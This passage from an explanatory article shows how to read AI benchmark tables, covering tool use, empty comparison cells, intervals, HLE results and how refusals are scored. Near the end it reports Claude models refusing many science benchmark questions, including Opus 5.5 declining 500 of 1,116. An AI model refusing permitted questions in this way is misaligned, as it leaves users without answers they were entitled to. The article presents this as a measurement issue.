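| NASA's ProgPy | −0.9 | +1.2 | Not run | Not run |
| The researchers' feature tools | +1.7 | Not run | −2.8 | Not run |
| The same, with validation tools | −0.7 | Not run | Not run | Not run |

The 15 trials cover 13 of the 28 possible pairings, because Luna tried Amazon's toolkit three times under different conditions. DeepSeek tried no toolkits. Luna accounts for nine of the trials, so the average change of −0.7 points mostly reflects its results. The average also weights every trial equally, so a trial of PyOD, which applied to only four of the 24 datasets, counts as much as a trial of a toolkit that applied to all of them.

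Chen and colleagues conclude that the toolkits did not move the scores, but their published intervals support only the weaker claim that no clear effect was found. Luna's score changed by +1.7 points with the feature tools, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to +7.4, so a useful gain remains possible. Only one of the 15 intervals excludes zero, the one for Astra's loss of 4.8 points with tsfresh. Even if no toolkit had any effect, this would happen by chance fairly often among 15 intervals. The intervals also don't include the variation between repeated runs.

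The study can detect larger effects. Luna's score rose by 5.8 points when it followed written designs that Astra had produced after working with the data. We can reasonably conclude that none of the tested toolkits made a difference about as large as the 12.7 points Astra lost with Luna's designs. It is unknown whether DeepSeek would benefit from any of the toolkits.

### Humanity's Last Exam in February 2025

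A table can label its tools clearly and still not settle the main comparison, as one set of results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* presented a system that browses the web and writes reports. The page listed the system's HLE score with those of eight other entries, and a footnote stated that deep research had browsing and Python. The next table rearranges four of the nine results to show which tools each model had.

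| System | No tools (%) | Browsing and Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.1 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1, text-only questions | 9.4 | Not reported |
| o3-mini at high effort, text-only questions | 13.0 | Not reported |
| Deep research | Not reported | 26.6 |

No row has both scores, and the only result in the right-hand column is for deep research, OpenAI's new system. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the system used an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. It therefore differed from o1 in at least three ways: a newer model, extra training and tools. OpenAI credited the training for the system's record scores, but the table can't show how much each difference contributed.

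Three further runs would have helped:

- Deep research's model without tools would have shown what browsing and Python added.
- o1 and o3-mini with the same tools would have shown whether the new model used them better.
- The early o3 with those tools, but without the browsing training, would have shown what that training contributed.

If tools never lower a score, deep research's lead over o3-mini would be at most 13.6 points when both have the same access to tools. That limit is approximate, because o3-mini answered only the questions without images. The table does show that deep research, as a complete system, answered about a quarter of the exam's questions correctly, and that the listed models without tools answered far fewer correctly. It gives no costs, so a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the extra correct answers were worth paying for.

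TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* reported a 183% improvement in less than two weeks. That figure compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored 9.4% without tools on part of the exam, with Deep Research, which scored 26.6% with tools on the whole exam.

### The same exam in November 2026

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. The company's earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Fable 5.2's lead is therefore 17.4 points over the earlier model without tools and 9.5 points over the same model with tools. The comparison with tools is fair only if both models had the same tools, token limit and list of blocked websites.

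Readers can't infer how much tools raised Fable 5.2's score from Mythos Preview's gain, because a stronger model may correctly answer some questions without tools that an older one had to look up. To rank Fable 5.2 against other companies' models, readers need those models' scores with tools and the conditions of those runs. Scores taken from each company's own announcement probably reflect different search engines, budgets and protections against leaked answers.

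Without those details, 74.2% is a score for the whole system, model and tools together, as 26.6% was in 2025. Comparing the two scores also needs care, because the exam had more than 3,000 questions when OpenAI tested deep research and now has 2,500. At the current size, the 95% interval around 74.2% is about plus or minus 1.7 points, so the choice of questions explains little of the 47.6-point rise. Newer models and better tools both contributed, in unknown proportions.

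Leaderboards can make it harder to find one model's scores both with and without tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because the official leaderboard, run by Scale AI, excludes tools. Each leaderboard is consistent about whether it allows tools, but a reader can measure the gain from tools only for a model that appears on both, and only if the two runs otherwise match.

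### How Artificial Analysis handles tools

The independent tester Artificial Analysis decides for each test whether models may use tools. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and includes a column that marks tool use. Models have tools in six of the tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, and these six tests make up 70% of the index. Models have no tools in the other three, which include HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of HLE.

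This is a sound way to compare models within each test, as long as the harness and budget also match. The index can't show how much a model gains from tools, because no test appears both with and without them. If one model leads another by three points overall, readers need the separate test scores to see whether the lead comes from the tests with tools. A model's HLE-Diamond result also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 74.2%, which was measured on a different set of questions and with tools.

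Sometimes a row in the results table needs to name more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes prompts flagged by its safety filters to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from tests such as HLE. Because both models contributed to the resulting index score of 64.9, the row should name them both.

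An alternative is to count refusals as wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top when Opus answered the prompts Fable refused, but fell significantly when refusals counted as failures. The choice matters even more in Science Edge Evaluation, where Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions and scored 30.6%, nineteenth of 28 models. It was right on 55.5% of the questions it answered, a higher percentage than the leading model's overall score. Those two percentages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that Opus is better at science. A table that lists refusals separately lets readers see that the model is unreliable for someone who needs an answer to every question, but fairly accurate when it answers.

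### Questions to ask about any table of scores

1. What exactly produced each score? Look for the model's version, reasoning effort, tools and harness, and for any other model that answered some of the questions.
2. Does each model have a score with tools and a score without them on the same questions? If two models have only one score each, and only one of them had tools, the table can't show which is the better model.
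3. Did the models being compared have the same tools, and could they complete every task with them? "With search" is not enough to establish this.
4. Who ran the rival models? Scores copied from several companies' announcements usually come from different harnesses and budgets.
5. How many prompts and harnesses did the evaluator try for each model? If the table keeps only the best result, check whether every model had the same number of chances.
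6. What did each run cost, and what were its limits? A model that could spend ten times as much on each question may owe its lead to the budget.
7. Is the difference larger than chance would produce? Find the number of questions and runs, and the counts of gained and lost answers if they are available.
8. How did the evaluator count refusals, crashes and missing answers? Recalculate the score the other way if the table gives the numbers.
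9. Could the agent have found the answers online? Look for a list of blocked sites and a check of the transcripts.
10. Does the headline depend on a cell that is empty? Write the scores as a grid, with models as rows and tool sets as columns, and see whether both numbers in the claimed comparison are in the same column.
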